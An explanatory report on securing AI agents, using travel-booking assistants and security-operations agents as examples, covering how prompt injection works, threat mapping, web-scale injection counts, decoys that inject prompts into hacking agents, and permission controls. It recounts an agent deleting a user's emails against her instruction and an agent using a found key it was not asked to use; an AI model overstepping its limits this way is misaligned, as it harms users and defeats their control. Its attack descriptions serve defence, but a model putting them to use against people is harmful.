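# Security by design for AI agents that act for people: travel-booking assistants and security operations centres

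## How an agent acts for someone, and how text can redirect it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out steps toward a goal someone has set. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as searching flights, sending an email or isolating a computer. Tools make the agent useful but also make its mistakes more serious. If a chatbot misreads a hotel's cancellation policy, it gives bad advice, but an agent may already have paid for the room. Some of these mistakes are overreach, meaning that the agent goes beyond what its user asked for, which can happen without an attacker. Others are caused by text that a stranger wrote and the agent read.

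### The agent loop

Suppose a user types, "Book me a hotel in Lisbon for the conference in my calendar, at no more than €180 a night." An ordinary program surrounding the language model first assembles one long text containing the standing instructions of the operator (the company that runs the agent), a description of each tool, and the user's request. It then sends this text to the model.

The model answers with more text. When it needs something from outside, that text is a tool call, which names a function and gives its inputs. The first call here is a calendar lookup for the coming month. The model cannot open the calendar itself, so the surrounding program runs the lookup, adds the result to the end of the text and sends all of it back to the model. The model now has the conference dates and produces a second call, this time for a hotel search. The search returns names, prices, descriptions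 and guest reviews, which the program also adds to the text. The cycle repeats until the model produces a reply to the user instead of another call.

Travel Weekly's *Agentic AI Turns Searches to Sales* is an early account of such a loop seen from the outside, in which a reporter booked a flight through Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. On the Southwest Airlines website, the agent selected the fare class, filled in the reporter's personal details and chose the requested flight. It then paused for approval, as the reporter had instructed, and paid with the card stored in the reporter's Southwest account.

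The model only proposes actions, and the surrounding program carries them out. A designer can therefore put a firm check in the program, which is a much better place for one than the text the model works from.

### Why instructions and data run together

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk in which Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security organisation OWASP, traced prompt injection to this design. The operator's instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has fetched all arrive in one sequence, and no mechanism reliably enforces different levels of authority among them. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the operator and the user more weight than a web page. But the markers are tokens too,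 and the extra weight is a learned tendency, which can fail on inputs unlike those in training.

Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form that expects a name or an address, and the database runs them. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the customer's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation, and it is hard to see what one would look like, since an agent is only useful if what it reads changes what it does. For example, if a hotel's page mentions building work in March, an assistant booking a March stay should look elsewhere.

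Prompt injection, named after the database attack SQL injection, is text in the material a model processes that the model follows as an instruction, against the wishes of the person it works for. For example, a guest review might cause a travel assistant to book a hotel its user never asked about. Untrusted text is anything the agent reads that someone other than its user or operator could have written, such as a meeting invitation that a stranger has sent to the user's calendar. Even an honest hotel's description is untrusted, because the agent cannot reliably tell it from a dishonest one.

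Fogel works for Pillar Security, a security vendor, and vendors benefit from alarm. But researchers from universities, Google, IBM and several smaller firms had reached much the same view a year earlier. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) thought it unlikely that general-purpose agents could offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on the current class of large language models (LLMs). They pointed to computer vision, where researchers have known for over a decade that small, deliberate changes to an image can fool a classifier, but still have no general solution.

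### A travel assistant and a security operations agent

The first running example is a travel assistant that can read its user's calendar, search for hotels and flights, hold passport data and make payments. Strangers write most of what it reads, including hotel descriptions, reviews, airline pages and invitations. The user wants a trip at a fair price, and a wrong purchase, a leaked passport number or a cancelled booking would harm them.

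The second agent works in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that watch an organisation's computers for intrusions and respond to them. Computers and networks constantly send the SOC logs and event records, called telemetry, such as who logged in, which program started and which outside address a machine contacted. Most SOCs gather telemetry in one searchable system, called a SIEM (security information and event management). The SIEM stores the records, compares them with detection rules and raises an alert when a rule matches. Many alerts have harmless causes, such as an administrator working late, so analysts begin with triage, sorting alerts into those that need investigation and those they can close. If an intrusion looks real, they take a response action, a step that changes the defended systems, such as blocking an address.

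The SOC agent in this example reads alerts and logs, closes alerts, and can isolate a computer, which cuts the machine off from the network while someone investigates. An intruder chooses many of the words the agent reads, even though they look technical and neutral, because file names, account names and the subject lines of phishing emails all end up in logs. A SOC agent therefore handles text from attackers as part of its ordinary work, while the travel assistant may go months without meeting a hostile page. The SOC agent can do harm by closing an alert that would have exposed an intruder or by isolating a healthy server that a hospital needs.

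### What the agent has the authority to do

A consequential action is one that spends money, reveals information, changes or deletes something, or affects other people. Paying for a room is an obvious example. Closing an alert is a less obvious one, but it removes a possible intrusion from an analyst's view. Even a search can be consequential if the query sends private data to someone else's server. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use the phrase more narrowly, for actions with negative side effects. The wider sense is easier to build into software because a program can recognise a payment without judging whether it will turn out badly.

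How much damage an injection can do depends on which of these actions the agent can take. Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its present task needs, and only for as long as it needs it. A travel assistant that is still comparing hotels, for instance, doesn't need a passport number and should not be able to fetch it. Organisations often break the rule by accident. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, gives the example of a calendar bot with access to everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

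Excess access leads to an old problem in computer security called the confused deputy, in which someone who lacks the authority to do something tricks a program that has it into acting for them. For example, an intruder who can't isolate a company's payroll server might get the SOC agent to do it. The joint guidance describes a hypothetical procurement case in which an organisation gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, when it deploys the agent. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. No alarm goes off, because the logs show a trusted agent doing things it has permission to do. In another scenario from the guidance, a malicious insider outside the privileged IT group gets an agent that installs software updates to delete firewall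 logs. The agent can do this because it has write access to the whole file system, far more than it needs to install updates.

Neither scenario is a real incident, so they are not evidence of how often this happens. But they show clearly where the fault lies, because in both the organisation had given the agent the power to cause harm long before the attack.

### Recognising bad text, or making it harmless

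One defence against prompt injection is a filter, often a second language model, that reads incoming text and blocks whatever resembles an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues grant that filters make attacks harder, since the attacker has to fool both the filter and the agent. They also class filters as heuristic, meaning that a filter often works but nobody can guarantee that it will work on the next input.

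A defence that often works is less useful against an adversary than against ordinary error, because an adversary can try again. If a filter misses one hostile text in a hundred and each attempt is independent, an attacker who plants a hundred such texts has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better. So a low attack success rate (the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal) does not by itself make it safe to connect an agent to a bank account.

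The other response is to assume that some hostile text will get through and to limit what it can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. They give six design patterns for this. The simplest either keep the results of actions from reaching the model or fix the list of actions before the agent reads anything from outside. For the travel assistant, the surrounding program could switch off the payment tool while the agent reads reviews. The agent then returns a shortlist, the user picks a hotel, and conventional code charges the price on the screen. A hostile review might still push a poor hotel up the list, but it could not make the agent pay.

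A product is secure by design when its security comes from its structure and default settings rather than from filters or user vigilance added later. For example, a payment tool can refuse every charge its user has not approved. By contrast, the pause in the Travel Weekly booking came at the reporter's request, and a safeguard like that protects only users who think to ask for it.

The six patterns work by preventing agents from carrying out arbitrary tasks, which is much of what people want agents for, and they still leave some harm possible. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. Hostile text in the calendar cannot change the recipient, which the plan has already fixed, but it can change the message. Fogel's talk also includes a warning about crude versions of the idea. In some attacks, a list of pre-approved commands made the attacker's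 work easier, because every command the attacker needed was already on it. In others, the agent's own output changed the boundaries of its sandbox. A sandbox offers little protection if the agent can edit its boundaries, and a list of permitted tools helps only if it also limits what the agent can do with each one.

The principle is harder to apply to the SOC agent. A travel assistant can finish its reading before anyone spends money, but an agent that isolates a computer because of what its logs contain is necessarily acting on untrusted text. Something other than the model, either fixed rules or an analyst, has to check the action before it happens.

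### Where deployment stands in late 2026

Travel agents of this kind have only recently become products. On 27 August 2026 Google announced hotel booking inside AI Mode, the conversational form of its search engine, for users in the United States. *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search* (Byers, 2026) describes how the user picks the room type, reviews details such as the cancellation policy and pays through Google Pay. Users still buy flights on the website of an airline or another seller. Byers, who manages the product, told the trade publication PhocusWire that hotels and booking sites receive only the data relevant to the booking, and nothing from the traveller's earlier searches or conversation, which applies the principle of least privilege to information.

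Booking.com followed in late September with an agent called Lola, which can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants, according to *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026). *Booking.com lance Lola, son assistant IA pour réserver vos voyages* (24matins, 2026) lists mistaken bookings and inaccurate confirmations among the remaining limits of such agents, so they can cause harm even without an attacker.

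Booking.com's parent company, Booking Holdings, is also funding a separate agent, Vayo. In October Vayo (2026) announced a private beta and a planned investment of $100 million. A month later it could book flights, hotels and activities, including those of competitors, according to *Booking.com母公司推AI訂位功能 連競爭對手商品都能代訂* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. It books through a direct connection to the supplier's systems or by operating the supplier's website as a person would. If a supplier refuses bookings by third parties, Vayo sends the traveller to the supplier's site to pay. Vayo also reads its users' email to find existing reservations. Its access is read-only, and most testers have let it see their whole mailbox history, according to 商傳媒's *砸億元投資 AI Agent 旅遊巨頭推信箱整合工具搶客* (2026). Read-only access stops the agent from altering or deleting mail, but the agent can still read both private information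 and text sent by anyone who knows the address.

Progress on flights has been slower. On 12 November Mastercard, the travel-technology company Travelport and two smaller firms announced that an agent had searched for, booked, paid for and ticketed a real flight. The user approved the itinerary and the amount, and the agent never saw the card number. FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) describes this as a demonstration, with no date for a commercial service. In the same week CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026) reported that United considers such bookings a security risk and a possible breach of federal rules. In a test by the consultancy Bain, agents working through ordinary websites regularly stalled on date pickers and fare selectors, sometimes looping for 10 to 20 minutes before giving up. 商傳媒 reported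 that, as of August 2026, AI tools still accounted for less than 1 per cent of hotel nights booked.

The evidence for security work is less specific. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies write that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, but they give no numbers, and those sectors include far more than SOCs. Fogel's impression is that most organisations are deploying agents faster than they can govern them. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Sorting duplicate alerts might qualify, but giving an agent the power to isolate a hospital's server would not.

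## Finding the weaknesses that attackers and defenders share

Advice to give agents only low-risk tasks is hard to follow without a way to tell which tasks those are. Even summarising hotel reviews can be risky if the agent also holds a payment card, because anyone who can post a review then has a possible route to the card. A designer can find most of these routes on paper, before writing any code.

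### Mapping paths from text to action

The procedure has four steps:

1. List everything the agent reads. Web pages and emails are obvious, but error messages, file names, the agent's own saved notes and the output of other agents belong on the list too.
2. Mark who can write each item. A hotel's page on a booking site, for example, may contain text from the hotel, the booking site and past guests.
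3. List the agent's consequential actions, including those that only reveal information.
4. Trace each path from untrusted text to a consequential action, and note what would go wrong if the text controlled the action.

The table below applies these steps to the travel assistant, the SOC agent and a hacking agent, which looks for flaws in computer systems and exploits them. Criminals use hacking agents, and so do penetration testers, whom organisations pay to attack their systems. A hacking agent has to read whatever its target sends back, which the defender controls.

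| Agent | What it reads | Who can write it | Consequential action | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Hotel descriptions and reviews | Hotels, booking sites, past guests | Pay for a room | The user pays for a dearer room than they wanted |
| Travel assistant | Calendar invitations | Event organisers, or anyone who knows the user's address | Send a query or a link to an outside site | A stranger learns about the user's other appointments |
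| SOC agent | File names, account names and email subjects in telemetry | Intruders, as well as ordinary staff | Close an alert | Analysts never see the intrusion |
| SOC agent | The same telemetry | Intruders, as well as ordinary staff | Isolate a computer | A healthy server goes offline |
| Hacking agent | Web pages, files and error messages on the target | The defender | Run a command on its own machine | The defender takes control of that machine |
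| Hacking agent | Passwords and keys it finds on the target | The defender | Log in with them | The defender detects the attack |

The designer has to break every path in the table by removing the text, removing the action, or putting a check between them.

Some paths run through a second reader, and these are easy to miss. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss an email assistant that might be allowed to write to coworkers without review. An attacker could use such a message to ask a coworker to approve a sensitive request or ignore a security alert, even though no data would leave the company. So the tracing should continue past the first action if that action produces text for another person or agent to act on.

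### The booking assistant and its untrusted user

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can do and what they want. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give one for a booking assistant that finds free slots in calendars and makes reservations through the systems of hotels and other providers.

Some of the threats come from the providers. Text in a hotel description might make the assistant always choose that hotel, take an expensive suite when the user asked for a simple room, or copy the user's personal data into the comments field of the booking. I think the last of these is the most instructive, because the user wanted the booking and the price is right, so a payment check would not catch it. Only a designer who had listed "fill in the comments field" as an action that reveals information would see the problem. A hostile calendar invitation could also stop the assistant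 from doing anything, or make it return a link that reveals other events in the calendar.

The user may also be the attacker. In one of the paper's examples, a customer reserves a table for six and, on the pretext of discussing dietary preferences, asks what allergies earlier customers have recorded. In another, an employee making a reservation also asks about a colleague's bookings that week, supposedly to plan a surprise party.

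The definition of untrusted text used so far leaves out the user's own request, but that request needs its own row in the table whenever the agent can reach something that the user cannot. The email assistant in the same paper has exactly the access its user has, so the user gains nothing by attacking it. But a booking assistant that serves many customers from one database can see more than any of them should, so any customer could use it as a confused deputy. For a customer-service chatbot with the same problem, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest blocking access to every other customer's data during the session.

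An honest user can also pass on hostile text, for instance by pasting in part of an attacker's website. So even a personal travel assistant, which has no other customers to protect, can't treat everything in the user's message as the user's own wish.

### Prompt injections on the live web

A map like this shows what could happen, but not how often it does. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made one of the first large counts of prompt injections on web pages. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. They then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discuss prompt injection.

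The researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 1.2 billion web addresses, or about eight pages per million. Further searches through Censys and Shodan, two services that index internet-facing machines, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

At that rate, an assistant that read fifty randomly chosen pages for each trip would meet an injection on roughly one trip in 2,500. But agents don't read pages at random. The rates were lower for air travel and banking sites than for shopping sites and job listings. An attacker targeting travellers would also put the text on pages that travel assistants read.

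In the Common Crawl data, site operators had written 81 per cent of the injections themselves. Third parties had written another 18 per cent in platform listings, such as job advertisements, and less than 2 per cent came from comments and other user posts. A designer who treats a site's own text as safe and only its reviews as suspect would therefore miss most of these injections.

The injections had various purposes, and Khodayari and colleagues gave some more than one label. In the combined data, 8,894 were meant to disrupt the system that read them, mostly by making it produce nonsense. Another 1,521 were meant to improve the reputation of a product, page or person, which is the kind a travel assistant should expect from hotels. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets. Many others were defensive. Of these, 4,093 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material,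 and 3,096 were meant to reveal whether a visitor was an AI.

Of these injections, 87 per cent were in places that a browser doesn't display or that the page's design concealed, so a user watching the agent browse can't be expected to catch them. For the map, "what the agent reads" has to mean everything the site sends, including what never appears on the screen.

The researchers tested 100 of the injections by having 13 models summarise the pages containing them, with each page supplied in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 per cent. Small models given plain text did worst, at 8 per cent, while the closed commercial models followed 0.6 per cent across all formats. Some of the low rates overstate the models' resistance, because the models often failed on long inputs before producing a usable answer. In six runs a model pointed out the injection and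 obeyed it anyway, so a warning from the model does not show that the attack failed.

The experiment involved only summaries and no tools, so it can't show how often a complete agent would carry out a harmful action. The counts are also a lower bound, because the search used known phrases, mostly in English, and could not detect hostile text on pages behind a login or on pages that show it only to AI agents.

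Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a similar search of several editions of Common Crawl, which found 32 per cent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Google published no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from a very small base. Most of what it found looked like pranks, self-promotion or attempts to keep AI agents away, and the few attempts at data theft were crude. The security company Forcepoint was more concerned by its own findings. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, its researchers took identical templates on several sites as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse, with 54 templates behind 95 per cent of the injections, but pranksters also copy from each other, so reuse does not necessarily mean that the tooling is organised.

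I'd treat hostile text on the open web as rare and mostly clumsy, but getting more common. That is somewhat reassuring for a travel assistant, but we can infer almost nothing from it about a SOC agent, because the hostile text that agent reads comes from an intruder already inside the network.

### Decoys for hacking agents

Of the injections meant to reveal AI visitors, 598 worked as honeypots, by getting an agent to contact an outside address or do something else that revealed it. A honeypot is a decoy, such as a fake server or file, that has no legitimate use, so anyone who touches it is suspect. Defenders have set honeypots for human intruders for decades, and since late 2024 researchers have been building them for AI agents that hack.

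*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents Mantis, an early and influential design that uses fake services with deliberate flaws. When an agent exploits one of the flaws, Mantis treats this as confirmation of hostile intent and puts a prompt injection into the service's reply. One version leads the agent into an endless tree of fake folders, where it wastes time and money. The other gets the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine.

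Mantis succeeded in more than 95 per cent of tests, counting a test as a success only if the attack failed and the sabotage worked. The researchers used three publicly available agents running on 2024 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and three practice machines rated "very easy". They chose easy machines because an attacker who can finish quickly gives the decoy the least time to work. No agent turned back after entering the fake folders. The agents were vulnerable because they were designed to treat replies from the target as guidance on what to do next and were allowed to run any command on the machine they worked from.

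*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) widened the range of weaknesses that a defender can use. Its tool exploits models' biases, limited memory and trouble with how text is split into tokens. It can hide valuable assets behind misdirection, expose AI intruders with planted credentials and trap agents in loops. The full trials used 11 practice machines.

Several papers from 2026 tested newer agents, with more mixed results. In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) put a decoy next to a real, exploitable flaw in a web application. A language model runs the decoy and adapts its replies to the intruder's actions. If the intruder keeps probing, the decoy tries to get the intruder to reveal its API key, a secret credential for an online service. The researchers tested eight hacking agents with two models each, three times per combination. The agents broke into the real target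 in 46 of 48 runs (95.8 per cent) without any defence and in 38 (79.2 per cent) with AgentTrap. The decoy captured a key in nine runs (18.8 per cent).

That reduction is modest, likely in part because the real flaw stayed open, so an agent could still exploit it and ignore the decoy.

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that starts before any attack. Two AI agents read the application's source code, predict where an intruder would probe, and plan decoy pages and credentials. During the attack, a router made of ordinary fixed code watches each visitor. If a visitor touches a decoy or attacks one of the predicted weak spots, the router treats them as a confirmed attacker and sends everything they do from then on to a "shadow", an isolated copy of the application with fake secrets in it.

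The first test used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as the attacker on 40 known web vulnerabilities. It compromised the real application in 26 tasks without the defence and in 5 with it. The second attacker was ARTEX, an open-source hacking framework that criminals and spies were using in real intrusions within weeks of its release in July 2026. On the same tasks, the defence reduced its successes from 20 to none, but only 31 of the defended runs were valid, so the true success rate could be as high as about 11 per cent. On 20 tasks that were not used to design the defence, ARTEX succeeded 15 times without the defence and never with it.

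In the defended runs, ARTEX broke into the shadow in 14 of the 40 original tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones, but the real application stayed intact. The remaining danger is the short period before the router confirms an attacker, which lasted a median of six requests on the original tasks.

Roh and colleagues did not compare their system with one that only blocks the visitors it detects, so their results don't show how much the decoys add. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) ran a smaller experiment that addresses this question more directly. A small language model tried to steal records from a system that leaked a real access key, and it succeeded in all 20 sessions. It failed in all 20 when Ghifiardi removed the leak, and in all 20 when Ghifiardi replaced the real key with a fake one. The fake key therefore prevented no more thefts than removing the leak did, but it let the defender identify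 the attacker and cut it off in 19 of the 20 sessions, which removing the leak could not do.

However, Ghifiardi's defender knew where the leak was, while the defender in the Gingerbread House experiments was not told which vulnerability the attacker could use. A decoy looks more worthwhile in the second case, because a defender who knows about a flaw should fix it instead.

In another of Ghifiardi's experiments, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the fake one it came across instead, and lost its access. This was overreach, since nobody had asked it to try keys it found. Honeypots rely on legitimate users never touching the bait, which is a less safe assumption when the users are agents. Ghifiardi sensibly concludes that the response should be limited and reversible, such as a 15-minute block.

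Defenders can also use decoys to identify what is attacking them. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built fake services that release something valuable only after the visitor supplies revealing information, such as a written change request. Models have recognisable writing habits, and many also give their own name when a form has a field for it. On two of the services, the researchers identified the right model out of 15 in 90 to 92 per cent of runs. They used a separate trap to identify the harness, the program that runs the model's tools, from details such as how long it waits for a slow command. This trap identified the right harness out of four in 92 per cent of runs.

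Attackers can tell their agents to give a false name. When the researchers did this, identification by declared name fell from 95 to 8 per cent, while identification by writing style fell only from 81 to 77 per cent.

### Whether agents learn to recognise decoys

Hacking agents are already getting better at spotting some kinds of trap. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues describe an agent called Rouxii, which correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97 per cent of cases when its instructions included clues to look for, and in 19 per cent when they didn't. They also found ordinary prompt injection unreliable against frontier models such as Claude Opus 5, and it revealed to the attacker that the whole environment was a trap. Mantis's 95 per cent should therefore be read as a result about the agents of 2024.

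The AgentTrap tests had similar results. Three of the eight agents ran on Claude models, which recognised the request for a key as an attempt to steal credentials and refused. Every key that Wang and colleagues captured came from an agent running on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's smaller Flash model revealed its key more often than the larger Pro model.

Agents don't always avoid the traps they recognise, though. In *Hacking the Hackers*, Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026), who work for the security vendor Horizon3.ai, compared 10,962 decisions by 21 AI models with those of 47 human red-teamers, who play the attacker in security exercises. They concluded that deception still works on AI, but for different reasons than it works on people. They found that agents keep acting on traps they say they have recognised, a finding Roh and colleagues cite. Similarly, in five reports to its operator, ARTEX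 labelled one item a decoy and presented another planted secret as genuine. Claude Opus 4.8 never reported a planted secret in 80 defended runs.

The router still protected most of the applications from Opus 4.8, because it reacts to what a visitor touches, whatever the visitor believes. I expect such defences to last longer than those that have to persuade a model of something. But an attacker who changed identity would start again as a new visitor, and one who recognised every decoy before touching it would give the router less evidence. Roh and colleagues tested neither case.

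### Where the two sides differ

Attackers' and defenders' AI agents share a weakness, because a hacking agent and a travel assistant both work from text that someone else controls. But how much harm this causes depends on the agent's position, and their positions are very different.

In the first Gingerbread House test, Claude Opus 4.8 both planned the decoys and carried out the attacks. The defence cut the attacker's successes from 26 to 5, and the defender's advantage can't have come from a better model. The defender had the source code, could prepare in advance and controlled everything the attacker saw. The test somewhat favours the defender, because the planning instructions included observations of this attacker on the same tasks.

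#### Control of the environment

A defender who owns the system under attack can fill it with decoys cheaply. In the Gingerbread House experiments, planning them required a median of about $2 and 7 to 16 minutes per application. An intruder facing a SOC agent controls much less, mainly the names and messages that end up in the logs, although later experiments on SOC agents show that this can be enough. The travel assistant is in the weakest position because its user controls almost nothing that it reads on the web. A claim about symmetry between attackers and defenders therefore can't treat all defenders alike, since a company protecting its own website has an advantage that a traveller lacks.

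Controlling the environment also doesn't help if the decoys are in the wrong place. In Ghifiardi's first experiment, an agent found a real leaked key and took the records in six requests without looking at any decoys.

#### Valuable access

A travel assistant needs a way to pay, and a SOC agent that can't affect real computers can't respond to an intrusion. But a hacking agent needs very little access of its own. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese expected careful attackers to run their agents in a tightly restricted sandbox, which would make taking over the machine almost worthless. For example, Strix, an agent in AgentTrap's results, runs its attack tools in a sandbox that cannot reach the process holding the API key, so it could not have given the key away even if the model had been fooled.

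In doing this, the attacker's side applies secure by design and loses very little. A travel assistant or a SOC agent can't give up its access so easily. I think this is the most important asymmetry, and it favours attackers.

#### Tolerance of errors

Decoys, like filters, are limited because an attacker who fails can usually try again. If attempts were independent, two tries against AgentTrap would raise the attacker's success rate to 95.7 per cent (1 − 0.208² ≈ 0.957), almost what it was with no defence. In practice the same agent tended to fail repeatedly, so a sensible attacker would switch to a different agent. A SOC agent can't retry in the same way, because nobody can undo a missed intrusion or an hour of downtime.

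The exception is an attacker who needs to stay hidden, because one touch on a decoy may end the operation. In a test on Google's cloud service, Ghifiardi blocked the attacker about a third of a second after an alert from a decoy login, without interrupting a legitimate client. Planted secrets also make an attacker's successes less trustworthy. ARTEX reported a fake secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid defended runs, and someone has to spend time finding out that it is worthless.

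#### The law

Criminals ignore the law, but a company that breaks into an attacker's machine may be committing an offence, and the machine may belong to an innocent person whose computer the attacker has taken over. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that such "hack-back" raises legal and ethical concerns, and they kept their experiments in isolated environments. The later paper *Say Shibboleth* treats methods that run code on an attacker's machine as not generally applicable for this reason. Most defenders therefore can't lawfully count on the strongest use of prompt injection against hacking agents. Delaying an intruder or sending them to a copy of the defender's own system is much easier to justify, though the defender still has to make sure that no real customer ends up in the copy.

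Rules set by AI companies also bind attackers and defenders unequally. *Say Shibboleth* could include few of the most capable commercial models in its tests because those models refused to carry out attacks. Access to Claude Opus 5 came through a special programme for security work. An attacker can avoid such refusals by using an open model. In one campaign that Palo Alto Networks investigated, exposed files showed that the attacker was using DeepSeek with a general-purpose harness called Hermes Agent. Refusals may therefore push attackers towards models that are easier to fool, if the AgentTrap results hold up. Those results come from only three runs per combination. No agent in the tests ran on both Claude and DeepSeek models, so the effect of the model is hard to separate from that of the agent.

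#### Shared models and frameworks

Many AI products run on the same few models, so a hostile text that works against one travel assistant may also work against its competitors. An attacker can test the text in private on any product that uses the same model. Attackers share this weakness because they tend to use popular public tools, so a decoy designed for one widely used framework can catch many unrelated groups. Such decoys are more practical because defenders can recognise a harness from its behaviour.

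However, agents that share a model don't necessarily share every failure. In the AgentTrap tests, five agents ran on the same small DeepSeek model. Two gave up the API key in every run, and the other three never did. The difference must lie in the programs around the model. Wang and colleagues attribute the resistance of one of the three, Strix, to its sandbox, but don't say what protected the other two.

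This is encouraging for a company that buys its model, since the surrounding program is the part it can change. It is also a reason to record each agent's model and framework in the threat map. If a travel assistant and a SOC agent share both, a weakness reported in one is a reason to check the other the same day. A second model used as a check protects less than it seems to if it is the same model under a different name.

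## Deciding what the agent is permitted to do

The most dependable way to block a path on the threat map is to limit the agent's permissions so that it cannot pay, delete or disclose anything its current task doesn't require. These limits work only if ordinary code enforces them.

### Why the model cannot enforce its own limits

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her main email inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she had told it to suggest what it would archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. The agent had followed her instructions for weeks on a small test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from the real one. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was running on.

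The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempted deletion and gives Yue's explanation that the agent lost her instruction during compaction. During compaction, an agent's program replaces a long history with a summary, because the model can take in only so much text at once. A small inbox may never reach that limit, which would explain why weeks of testing didn't reveal the problem. All these accounts go back to Yue's own posts, so the exact number of emails is uncertain.

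The agent had delete access the whole time, and only a sentence in its text prohibited deletion. If the program had granted only read access, it would have blocked every deletion, whatever the summary left out. Yan (2026) cites the case in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* to make the same point, that a written instruction is not necessarily an enforced boundary.

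### Identity, scope and time

An agent that logs in with its user's password can do everything the user can, and its actions appear in the logs as the user's. It should have its own account, so that an administrator can give it less access than the user has, see what it did, and shut it down without locking the user out. For example, a calendar service might issue a travel assistant a separate credential for one person's calendar. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) also ties each permission to a single session, so one conversation with an assistant cannot use permissions from another.

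The new account should start with almost no access. When the user asks for a trip, the surrounding program adds grants for that task. Each grant needs limits on the resource, the operation, the argument values and the time. For example, "Read the entries for 9 to 12 March in this user's calendar, once, within five minutes" sets all four limits, while "Access to the calendar" is far too broad. A stranger's invitation might still mislead an agent with the narrower grant, but the agent could not look up the user's medical appointments in April.

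The program should revoke the grants when the task ends. Expiry times cover cases where it fails to, for example because the agent crashed halfway through a booking.

Revoking an agent's access cannot undo a disclosure. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto, quoted in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026), points out that a user can withdraw an agent's access to a credit card but cannot take back the transactions it has already read. Granting access late is therefore safer than relying on revoking it early.

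### Permission for a tool and permission for its arguments

Most developers build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the loop between the model and its tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audits the public source code of three: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three let the developer choose which tools the agent can call, but by default none of them checks whether the agent has permission to use the particular values the model supplies. A refund tool without this check accepts any well-formed account number, including an attacker's, which makes the agent a confused deputy. Developers can add the check themselves.

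To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic fed LangChain a fixed model output that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain made the change in a mock payment system. ScopeGate, a control that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, blocked the same call. ScopeGate is ordinary code that runs after the model proposes a call and before the tool acts on it. It checks that:

- the operator's policy covers the tool;
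- every restricted argument is on a list of allowed values;
- any payment amount is a finite number between zero and a ceiling;
- the call carries a reference that prevents the same request from going through twice, where the policy requires one.

It refuses everything else, including any call that causes an error during the checks.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared unauthorised calls. In a further test, a language model had 40 attempts to get past it and saw the reason for each refusal. The model produced 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate blocked them all. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls. An earlier version's ceiling check accepted an amount that was not a number, so even a simple check needs hostile testing. The same person wrote ScopeGate and its tests, and one attacking model with 40 attempts is a modest challenge.

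An agent such as a travel assistant is likely to need this check more often if it runs on a cheaper model. Across 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic found that the 12 cheaper ones attempted the unauthorised action in 60 per cent of trials on average, compared with 19 per cent for the 15 flagship models.

A list of allowed values suits a merchant with one payout account, but the hotel a travel assistant will pay is not known in advance. The program can record the supplier's identifier when the user picks a hotel from the shortlist. The payment grant then allows only that identifier.

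### How a capability token works

A capability token is an unforgeable, limited grant that a program must present to carry out a particular action. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built AgentCap, a system that issues a new token for each approved request. AgentCap sits between the agent and tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting the two.

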